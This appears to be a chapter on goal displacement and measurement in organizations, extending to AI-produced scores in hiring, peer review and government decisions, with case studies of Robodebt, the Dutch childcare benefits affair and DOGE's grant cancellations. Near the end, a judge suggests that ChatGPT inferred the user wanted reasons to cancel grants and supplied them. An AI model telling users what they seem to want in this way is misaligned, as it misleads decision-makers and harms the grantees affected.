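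According to Utah Digital Newspapers, O'Connor in 1958 described the future foundation as an organized force flexible enough to take on new health problems. He started with the organization's abilities and then looked for diseases to match, much as von Braun did at Marshall. Birth defects were still a worthwhile cause. According to PBS, by 1954 the foundation received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis or heart disease. Moving some of the money to other diseases may well have done more good than spending all of it on polio.

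Polio patients still depended on the old goal and had reason to worry. They wrote in the Toomey Gazette's *National Foundation "Explains" New Policy To Gazette* (1959) that the foundation had helped nearly all of them financially "in a staggering way". They also wanted to become independent of such help. The foundation had promised in 1958 to continue polio care as long as patients needed it, but they now had to share its attention with people who had other conditions.

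### Displaying a metric and carrying on

All these organizations changed what they did when they were measured, but a rival theory predicts that many will not. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt offices, plans and procedures because other people expect a respectable organization to have them. Doing so brings money and trust, whether or not it improves the work. But rules that satisfy outsiders often suit the work badly. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit a teacher's pupils. Organizations therefore keep the official structure and let their staff work as they think best, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

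They thought it was common where outsiders cannot easily judge results, as in schools and hospitals. A factory that makes bad cars loses customers, but few people can tell how much a school has taught. They argued that such organizations avoid collecting data on their own performance and inspect their staff only as a formality. They wrote, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith, and the staff sort out problems informally.

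Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that if a funder asks such an organization for a metric, it will appoint somebody to produce the figure and otherwise carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan cited Merton's 1940 essay on the ritual importance of following rules, in which officials apply a rule even when it harms the work. They predicted instead that staff would ignore the rule so that they could do the work. Decoupling can therefore protect an organization's purpose, as when a teacher files a lesson plan for the inspector and then teaches what the class needs.

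Some responses to the English targets were decoupling of this kind. An ambulance service that recorded an 8.5-minute journey as under eight minutes changed its records, but its drivers may have worked exactly as before. Other responses changed the work itself, as when some trusts reportedly brought in extra doctors and moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. Both kinds of response probably sometimes occurred in the same trust.

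In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) examined how often organizations adopt practices only for show. They interviewed leaders of 200 randomly sampled charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three said they had a strategic plan or were writing their first one, and 80 of them discussed it in enough detail to analyze. A strategic plan sets goals for the next few years. Most had written one at least partly because of a particular problem or because someone, often a funder, wanted it. Of the 80 plans, 24 existed only on paper. One director could not find the plan, and another called it a doorstop. But 49 charities had made planning part of their regular work.

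So pure display was less common than Meyer and Rowan's theory might suggest. These numbers are approximate, because the researchers relied on directors' accounts and two coders agreed on how to classify the plans' use only 74 percent of the time. Directors may also have exaggerated how seriously they took their plans, in which case the figures understate how common paper plans were.

Organizations can also adopt a plan in good faith and then fail to carry it out. The leader of an infertility support group said that her organization had enjoyed making its plan, then realized it could not afford the staff to carry it out. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews at 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical outside pressure had decoupled their policies from their practices in different ways and for different reasons,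 sometimes without planning to.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think that the older gap between policy and practice now matters less than the gap between policies and their results, which they call means–ends decoupling. Because outsiders increasingly demand transparency, organizations carry out their policies, but nobody knows whether the policies achieve anything. A charity might record every conversation with a homeless client without knowing whether the records help anyone find a home. Bromley and Powell argue that this makes organizations more complicated, keeps them constantly reforming, and often diverts money from their main goals.

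Means–ends decoupling closely resembles goal displacement, but the charity's staff may sincerely believe that keeping records helps their clients. They have displaced a goal only if they would keep the records even after learning that the records made no difference. Where results are hard to observe, nobody may ever find out whether the records help, and it can be impossible to tell the two conditions apart for years.

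### What makes displacement more likely

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked displacement to goals that are hard to pin down. People can tell when a goal such as curing polio has been achieved, and the foundation's members had to choose a new one openly. A law school that aims to provide good legal education can drift towards whatever raises its rank without anyone being able to say exactly when it went wrong.

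But Meyer and Rowan expect intangible goals to encourage decoupling, so intangibility alone does not determine what an organization will do. The Bay Area charities and the law schools both had vague goals. Funders often wanted to see that a charity had a plan, and many seem to have asked for nothing more. Applicants acted directly on a law school's rank each year, so the school could not keep the ranking separate from its work. This suggests that a vague goal leads to decoupling if outsiders only ask for a document, and to changed priorities if money and reputation depend on a number. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a comparison between different kinds of organization, and nobody has tested it properly.

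Heavy rewards have mixed effects. England attached stronger rewards and penalties to its targets than Wales did, and got shorter waits but also more incentive to cheat. The size of the reward also affects how people approach next year's target. Soviet managers knew that planners would raise the target after a good year, and the economist Alec Nove observed that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105 percent, never by 125. Such a director had good reason to produce less than he could, even though he had not forgotten the factory's purpose.

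Outside auditors make gaming harder when they check whether the figures are true. Bevan and Hood thought England had an "audit hole", because hospitals supplied much of the data the government used to rate them and nobody checked it systematically. The National Audit Office found that staff at nine trusts had improperly altered nearly 6,000 waiting-list records. At five of the trusts, the changes came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Ministers also had little reason to look closely, since better figures made them look successful.

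Auditors who check whether staff have followed a procedure may have the opposite effect. Organizations create committees and departments to deal with the audit, and employees learn to produce evidence of good work alongside the work or instead of it. Inspecting a clinic's appointment forms would not have stopped its nurse from throwing away vaccine. Bevan and Hood wanted the first kind of audit, with more visits in person and some unpredictability about what inspectors would examine. They noted that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from staff.

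Discretion gives staff room to protect a purpose, but also to redefine it. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about what he called street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, whose daily decisions largely determine what a public service is. A caseworker with discretion can spend an extra hour on a family in trouble, even if the office only counts closed cases. But Lipsky also argued that overworked staff protect themselves by lowering their idea of what the job requires. A teacher with 40 pupils may decide that keeping order is success enough. She has then displaced a goal without any metric prompting her to.

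Adding measures seems to restrain gaming only if they cover what people would otherwise neglect and no single number decides everything. Blau's eight indices worked better than a single count because they included the result the agency wanted and penalized hurried work. The English ratings used about 50 kinds of target, but managers concentrated on the few they could lose their jobs for missing. The law school ranking combined many measures, but the schools cared about the total and worked on whichever part was easiest to improve.

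Professional norms may be the strongest restraint, though the evidence is mostly from small cases. Blau's cooperative interviewers shared an idea of good service that did not depend on the indices. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government could withdraw its status as a transplant center. The later star rating system did not count such deaths, so they would not have lowered the trust's rating.

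But professional commitment does not guarantee good work. In the 1990s many more children than expected died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The official inquiry described the staff as people who cared, and the hospital had not tried to hide its death rates. Some staff were distressed by what was happening, and Bevan and Hood thought inspectors might have learned about the problem from them by visiting in person.

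## What AI-produced scores do to the people they judge

People or simple formulas produced the waiting times, interview counts and law school ranks in those field studies. An AI-produced metric is a score, grade or ranking that an AI system generates and an institution uses to make a decision. One example is a language model's mark on a student's essay, if the mark counts towards the course grade. Another is an AI-ranked list of job applicants, if the recruiter calls only the people at the top. Developers also use one language model to grade the answers of others, and choose between versions by those grades.

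Cost is one reason to use AI-produced scores. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, collected about 4,000 picture captions and had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade them. ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's programming. The students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

A library's loan count is correct if it matches the number of loans that took place, but no such fact determines whether an AI system is right to give a cover letter 7 out of 10. An auditor can check whether the system gives the same letter a 7 twice, but beyond that can only compare the score with somebody else's opinion or with how the applicant later did in the job.

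A large trial of AI peer review falls just outside the definition because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was part of the review process at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, from August to November 2025. Each of 22,977 papers received one AI-written review alongside at least two human ones, and the AI replaced no human reviewers. The system wrote all its reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. The trial is a useful comparison because it shows how people treat an AI's judgment when it comes as comments.

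### Counts that AI inflates

AI can also change what an ordinary metric means, even when AI doesn't calculate it. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

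The researchers found little sign of the padding that a target like this encourages. Developers could have raised their count with little effort by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain began when each developer started using AI and had little to do with the date of the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, a rough sign of bad code, fell slightly. This measure can miss faults that take months to appear, and He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measure what the added code accomplishes.

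Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code became finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that software releases rose by only 30 percent. The researchers did not estimate releases for agents that work alone, which cannot release software themselves. New apps became more common in four app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use.

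They attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing changes, testing them and finding out what users want. A manager who counted changes to the code would have seen output more than double while releases rose by less than a third. This can happen without anyone gaming the count. The count worked as a guide to finished software as long as writing code took much of the effort, but AI has made writing code much less work. The count is still correct and everybody understands it, so the manager can switch to counting releases. Knowing what to do is harder when AI also does the judging.

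### Going along with the score

If a score replaces a rule, Merton's theory predicts that reviewers will follow it even in cases it was not designed for. After some years they should also lose the ability to recognize those cases, which would be a form of trained incapacity. It would count against the theory if reviewers overruled the score more often in unusual cases than in ordinary ones, and if they judged as well as ever once they stopped using it.

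Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. In some rounds they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had set either to be balanced or to favor one racial group. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. They did so even when the recommendations ran against common stereotypes, so they were not simply using the AI to excuse existing prejudices.

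This is good evidence that people follow a system's errors, but weaker evidence for Merton's account. The researchers had picked work histories of similar quality, so participants who took the advice seldom had to pass over a much better candidate, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. Participants who first took a short test of their own unconscious associations could also be 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This fits Merton's account less well, because officials who regard a rule as sacred should not change so easily.

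People seem to defer less to AI when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when professionals did something close to their usual work. A recruiter who must clear 200 applications by lunchtime may still defer as the online workers did, because both have reason to hurry.

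As pull requests multiplied at the software company, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. The share that people commented on fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. This drop seems to come from the heavier load more than from deference to the AI reviewer. The median human reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the load per reviewer doubled, and reviewers approved most of the extra ones without comment. These reviewers resemble Lipsky's overworked teachers more than Merton's officials.

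*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger dataset of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, before AI agents were common. The rate fell even for code with no sign of AI authorship, which suggests that reviewers have less attention to give to any code.

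At AAAI-26, reviewers read AI reviews that gave no scores. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8 percent reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 percent disagreed that it had. Some may have been influenced without noticing, and people who answer a voluntary survey may not be typical. Still, the figure is low, which may be partly because the reviews gave reasons without scores. A reader can check a criticism of an experiment against the paper and find it mistaken, which isn't possible with a bare score. No one seems to have tested this explanation by giving some reviewers an AI's reasons and others only its score.

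There is little evidence on whether people lose skill by relying on AI. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode programmers' ability to evaluate and debug code, and some people at AAAI-26 feared that reviewers would get worse at reviewing. But none of these studies took an AI's judgment away after a few years to see how well people did without it. An institution could easily test for this by hiding the score in a random tenth of its cases. The reviewers would stay in practice, and the hidden cases would show how much the score sways them and whether their own judgment is declining.

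Deferring to a score becomes goal displacement when a recruiter learns that high scorers do badly in the job and keeps choosing them because they score well. An hour-long experiment is unlikely to produce such a recruiter. That would take a study that followed recruiters for years and told them how their hires had turned out.

### Writing for the grader

Goodhart's law predicts that people will shape their work to suit the grader until the score is a worse measure of quality. This prediction would be wrong for AI-produced scores if people did the same work no matter who or what graded it, or changed it only in ways that made it better.

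Almog and colleagues tested this by asking 208 people to describe 20 pictures each and paying a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. They told about half of the participants that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent less time on each. They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent in the other group. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower marks to those from the ChatGPT group.

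Whether the work got worse depends on whether one adjusts for the extra length. Without that adjustment, the human graders gave the ChatGPT group slightly higher marks, 5.07 out of 9 against 4.97. Longer captions often contain more detail, so some of the extra length was probably worth having. The participants may also have misjudged their graders. The ChatGPT group wrote more, but an extra 100 characters was worth only half a point from ChatGPT, compared with about a point from the human graders.

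Job applicants also act on guesses about AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Participants adjusted their ratings for a human assessor too, but more than twice as much for an AI. If an employer had accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27 percent of the participants would have got through with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

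The adjustment depended on a belief about AI that may be false. In another study, some participants wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to take account of emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. Telling applicants that a person would decide after an AI made a recommendation also reduced the effect, but did not remove it.

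Some applicants hold back when a machine interviews them. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) summarizes research on AI interviews in which candidates spoke less, showed fewer expressions and did less to manage the impression they made, largely because they were stressed and uncertain and the interviewer did not react to them.

Most participants in these experiments had no feedback and could only guess what would raise their scores, but their behavior still made the assessment less informative. In the usual account of Goodhart's law, people first discover what raises the score. People who apply for dozens of jobs will have more to go on, and some already take classes in getting past hiring software. What they learn will depend on what AI graders score highly.

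Many AI judges reward length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve AI judges with human ones and found that, for most languages and criteria, a majority of the AI judges chose the longer of two answers more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found the same tendency in most of the five models it tested, though Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers. Choosing the longer answer can be correct, as when the shorter one is a cut-off version of it. In those cases, all five models picked the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time.

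AI judges also tend to overrate text from their own model or related models, which researchers call self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* found it in most of the pairs it examined. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even after controlling for content quality.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied how such preferences could affect applicants. They matched 50 real CVs to each of ten job advertisements and had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then scored the applications, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, their scores depended noticeably on which model had written it. Every evaluator marked down letters from the small models that an applicant can run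 free on a laptop. Adding the CV cut the largest advantage for any letter-writing model from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a ten-point scale.

Even when the evaluator had the CV, about two in every 25 strong candidates lost their place under the worst combination of models because of the software that had written their letters. But candidates counted as strong if the text of their CVs closely resembled the job advertisement, which is itself a proxy. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of writing tool changes candidates' rankings, but not that employers would end up with worse staff. The effect also varied by evaluator. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own letters when it also had the CV, so an employer that tests several models could avoid some of the problem.

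AI reviewers of scientific papers may have a similar weakness. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they gave higher scores to AI-written papers. Human judges then compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, one by a person and one by an AI. They preferred the human paper 56.7 percent of the time and the AI paper 33.3 percent. The researchers had chosen the pairs with the widest gaps in the AI reviewers' scores, so people and AI reviewers probably disagree less about ordinary papers.

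### What the grader leaves out

When the College Board's tests left out writing, teachers warned that schools would stop valuing it. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner called measurement of this kind "purely self-fulfilling". On his account, an institution will gradually care less about any quality its AI grader cannot score. That would not happen if AI learned to score the quality well, or if people kept insisting on it even though the score left it out.

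Novelty is the quality most at risk in peer review. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that every language model it tested largely overlooked novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses and focused on technical validity. *NovBench* (2026) looked closely at two models and found that their positive comments on novelty mostly repeated the authors' claims, sometimes exaggerating them. When a paper had several new ideas, the models often missed some of them.

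The system at AAAI-26 was more elaborate than these, but it had the same trouble. The most common complaint in the written feedback was its weak judgment of novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by inserting flaws into published papers. In its final reviews, the system identified 76 percent of the correctness flaws but only 45 percent of the significance flaws. An earlier step that looked only at significance had found 53 percent of the significance flaws, so some of them never reached the final review.

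AI reviewers can also fail to tell good work from outstanding work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared the ratings of three models with those of human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. The models' ratings broadly matched the conference's acceptance decisions. Human reviewers also gave higher ratings to papers chosen for talks than to those accepted as posters, but none of the models did. A conference that relied on such ratings would have little basis for choosing its talks, and might eventually decide that the distinction between talks and posters did not matter much.

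A grader can also penalize doubt. *PRISM* (2026), an automated test of human and AI reviewers, checks their comments on novelty against published papers. When human reviewers raised reasonable suspicions that no other paper could confirm, such as that a paper's test data had leaked into its training data, the test marked them down. If a conference graded its reviewers this way, they would have a reason to keep such suspicions to themselves.

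These gaps may close. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, built a system that lists what a paper claims is new, finds related papers and compares them. On 182 ICLR submissions, it agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3 percent of the time. If that agreement continues to improve, what happened to writing in the College Board's tests need not happen to novelty. Winner might reply that the system scores one kind of novelty, difference from papers it can find. A question that nobody had thought worth asking is also new, and comparing it with earlier papers may not show why it matters. A conference that adopted the score could come to mean only the first kind when it asked for novel work.

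These findings show what AI graders miss, but not that anyone has stopped caring about it. The complaints at AAAI-26 are evidence that reviewers still care. If the complaints stopped even though AI reviews had not become any better at judging novelty, that would be a better sign that Winner was right.

Goergen and colleagues found an early hint among applicants. People who expected an AI assessor also rated themselves lower on creativity, on ethical and social considerations and on willingness to take risks. They probably still cared about these qualities but played them down because they thought the AI would ignore them. But an employer that receives thousands of such applications will see little creativity in them, and may conclude that it isn't worth looking for at that stage.

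### Reading instead of counting

Many proxies exist because nobody has time to read everything. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90 percent of those whose firms had recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants. 88 percent agreed that qualified people dropped out of consideration because their résumés did not match the job description exactly. An AI that can read may recognize that someone who ran a field hospital can manage a clinic, even if the word "clinic" isn't in the résumé.

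AI might also help with the cases that Merton worried about. The benefits office's form has no box for a jammed door, but a system that reads the man's letter could identify the problem and send his case to a supervisor. The office would have to choose to use the system this way, though. If it asks only for a score between 1 and 10, the jammed door may lower or raise the man's score, but the supervisor will never hear about it.

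Reading also has a weakness, because a well-told story can sway the reader. Pagan and colleagues found something like this when scores changed with the style of the letter. The evaluators were much harder to sway once they had the CV, and they agreed closely on which candidates were better. This supports the case for AI as a reader, because seeing more of the applicant's record made a polished letter matter less, whereas a simple count cannot use the extra material.

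The best evidence for the opposite case measures what happened after the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field trial by Jabarian and Henkel that compared AI interviewers with human ones across 53,660 job applications. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions either way. With AI interviewers, more applicants got offers, more started work and more stayed through the early period of the job. These results mean more than agreement between an AI's scores and a recruiter's, because employers care whether people start and stay. But the AI only conducted the interviews, so the trial gives less support to employers who want it to judge the applicants too.

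The AAAI-26 survey also suggests that AI reviews can find problems that human reviewers miss. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. The conference had kept its human reviewers, so it could use both kinds of review.

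An AI-scored interview is of little use if good applicants refuse to take it. *Better Together* (2025), which examines what AI interviews add to the résumé, cites an experiment in which requiring an AI-scored interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53 percent. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out. *Better Together* also found that people who completed its AI interview were more likely to report a new job later, even if they had failed it. Completing the interview may therefore have been partly a crude proxy for how much someone wanted a job.

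Crude proxies at least vary between employers, so an applicant without a degree may fail one firm's filter and pass the next firm's. If many firms buy the same AI reader, an applicant it misjudges will be misjudged at all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of real recommendations from a hiring vendor, which found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. People who applied for several jobs through the vendor were also more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the employers had decided independently. Ten percent of those who made four applications were rejected every time, though some of them may have been poor candidates for all four jobs.

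## Who controls AI-produced scores

A job applicant can do little if every firm uses the same AI to score applications and it misjudges them. Other people chose the AI, decide how much its score counts and could stop using it. Michels, Selznick and Winner all wrote about people with this kind of control, and each of their theories suggests how running the measure could distort an institution's purpose.

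### Three predictions

Michels wrote that once members could no longer judge their leaders' work, their control became "purely fictitious", and they had to make do with summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. If the same happens with scoring systems, the few people who understand a system would probably become hard to replace or question, while ministers, trustees and front-line staff would see only its summaries. This prediction would be weaker if outsiders could easily examine and overturn a score, or if the people who understood the system best had no say in its use.

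In Selznick's study, the Tennessee Valley Authority's agricultural staff adopted the outlook of the partners they relied on. An institution that depends on a supplier for its scores might likewise come to want whatever the supplier can deliver. The prediction fails if the institution overrules or replaces the supplier without changing its aims, or if its aims changed before the supplier arrived.

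Winner argued that a system with a near monopoly of information can define the shortage or need that it then meets. He adds in *Autonomous Technology* that its managers need not lie to do this, since they may simply publicize their information very selectively. A scoring system should therefore tend to report a lot of whatever its owners bought it to detect. Independent figures that showed a smaller problem and led the owners to cut the system back would be evidence against this.

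The best-documented cases are scandals, which investigators examined because something had gone badly wrong. These cases can show how control over a score works, but not how often it goes wrong.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, that demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. A computer program that did not use AI compared tax records with welfare records and did some division. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and testimony, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

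Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the whole year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. His employer reported A$26,000 for the year. The program would spread that evenly over 26 fortnights and treat him as having earned A$1,000 in each one, including those when he was out of work, so he would appear to owe money.

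Before the scheme, officers at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, checked the roughly 20,000 files a year where overpayment looked most likely. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff work as possible. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not, the program averaged their income and raised a debt, and the department could add a 10 percent penalty. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in pilots, so officials could expect averaging to settle most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

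The law used fortnightly income, but the available data were often annual. Officials changed the working definition of income to fit the data, which is very close to reverse adaptation.

Winner's prediction about needs also holds up fairly well. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through averaging. That estimate treated hundreds of thousands of mismatches between records as probable debts. But a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and officers had probably already found most of the money in the 20,000 files they checked each year. The scheme never reached its promised savings. However, the government was already looking for large savings before officials proposed the scheme, as a minister had proposed a government-wide strategy for recovering debts in 2014.

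Michels's prediction fits less well, because averaging is easy to understand (it only requires dividing by 26) and many people saw the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the method might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.

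The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it. Control of the scheme depended on who saw the legal advice and had little to do with expertise. Staff who understood the risks gained no influence from knowing about them. According to SBS, the royal commission found that employees felt unable to raise risks and that their superiors often saw criticism as delay.

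No outside company produced the scheme's debts, but Social Services depended on Human Services to run the payments. By 2017 Social Services had obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought averaging acceptable as a last resort, and its head assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. This looks like Selznick's agricultural staff defending their partners, but both departments also served ministers who wanted the savings, which explains Social Services' change of position equally well. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to improve the scheme but, far from bending to suit this supplier, never took receipt of its critical report.

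The Ombudsman is a better example of dependence because he relied on the departments for information, and Human Services staff had considerable input into his April 2017 report. He concluded that the debts the scheme raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later appellants probably did not know about them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalized or acted on it. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling.

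A second court case led to a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. In November 2019, almost three years after critics had described the fault in detail, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

According to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, from 2013 the Dutch tax authorities gave every claim for childcare benefit a risk score between 0 and 1. The score was supposed to show how likely a claim was to be wrong or fraudulent. The system was far simpler than a modern language model, but it was harder to check than Robodebt's division because it adjusted itself. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of its categories was whether the claimant had Dutch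 citizenship. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a discriminatory loop in which the system flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals.

A civil servant had to review each flagged claim by hand but was not told why its score was high. A reviewer who knows only that a family is suspicious has to look for anything wrong, and a missing receipt can seem to confirm the suspicion. Eychenne describes Leigh-Anne Jansen, who had to prove in 2014 that her family had spent its benefit on childcare. She sent the details, and the tax office asked for more documents without saying which ones. Her payments stopped, and she then received demands for thousands of euros.

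The reviewers resemble Michels's party members, who could not judge what their leaders told them. But these accounts don't identify any experts who gained power by understanding the model. Perhaps nobody in the office understood a given score well enough to defend or question it. Managers could still insist that staff use it.

Amnesty International also says that the authorities had to prove the system was efficient, which gave them an incentive to seize as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. If officials acted on that incentive, a wrongly accused parent who paid would have counted as a success, and each recovery would have seemed to confirm the need for the system. This fits Winner's prediction well. But Amnesty was campaigning for a ban on such systems, and an incentive doesn't show how many officials acted on it.

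Parents had little chance to contest a score they did not know about. Heikkila, a journalist at Politico, reports that the authorities' use of the algorithm only became public in 2019, and that there were tens of thousands of victims, including a mother whose ordeal lasted nine years.

Even professional investigators find such systems hard to examine. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, spent two years and made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to get the code, model and training data behind similar scores. It obtained the model that the city of Rotterdam used to score people on welfare. It also found that some agencies deploy these systems without necessarily understanding them.

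That gives some support to Selznick's prediction. An agency that can't read its own scoring system will struggle to tell a supplier that the scores are wrong, and may find it easier to adjust what it asks for. This is a reason to expect agencies to depend on suppliers, but neither Dutch case documents an agency that changed its aims to suit one.

### Grants judged by ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency, pays for research, archives and museums. Expert panels review each application, then staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the agency's head decides. One senior official could remember only a couple of grants being cancelled in about two decades, each because the recipient had broken the terms.

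In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. A federal judge's ruling on the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how this happened. President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so NEH staff rated each grant awarded under the previous administration by how closely it related to DEI. Two men in their twenties who had never worked on grants then took over. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending.

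One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI and asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT labeled a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes as DEI, along with a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT also flagged a museum's air-conditioning system. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. Rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and without the words "at all" would help test this.

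ChatGPT's answers probably did not decide how many grants survived. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the previous administration. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was a "clean slate", and another official said that DOGE also wanted to end grants that merely did not fit the new government's priorities. For many grants, ChatGPT supplied a reason after someone had settled the general result.

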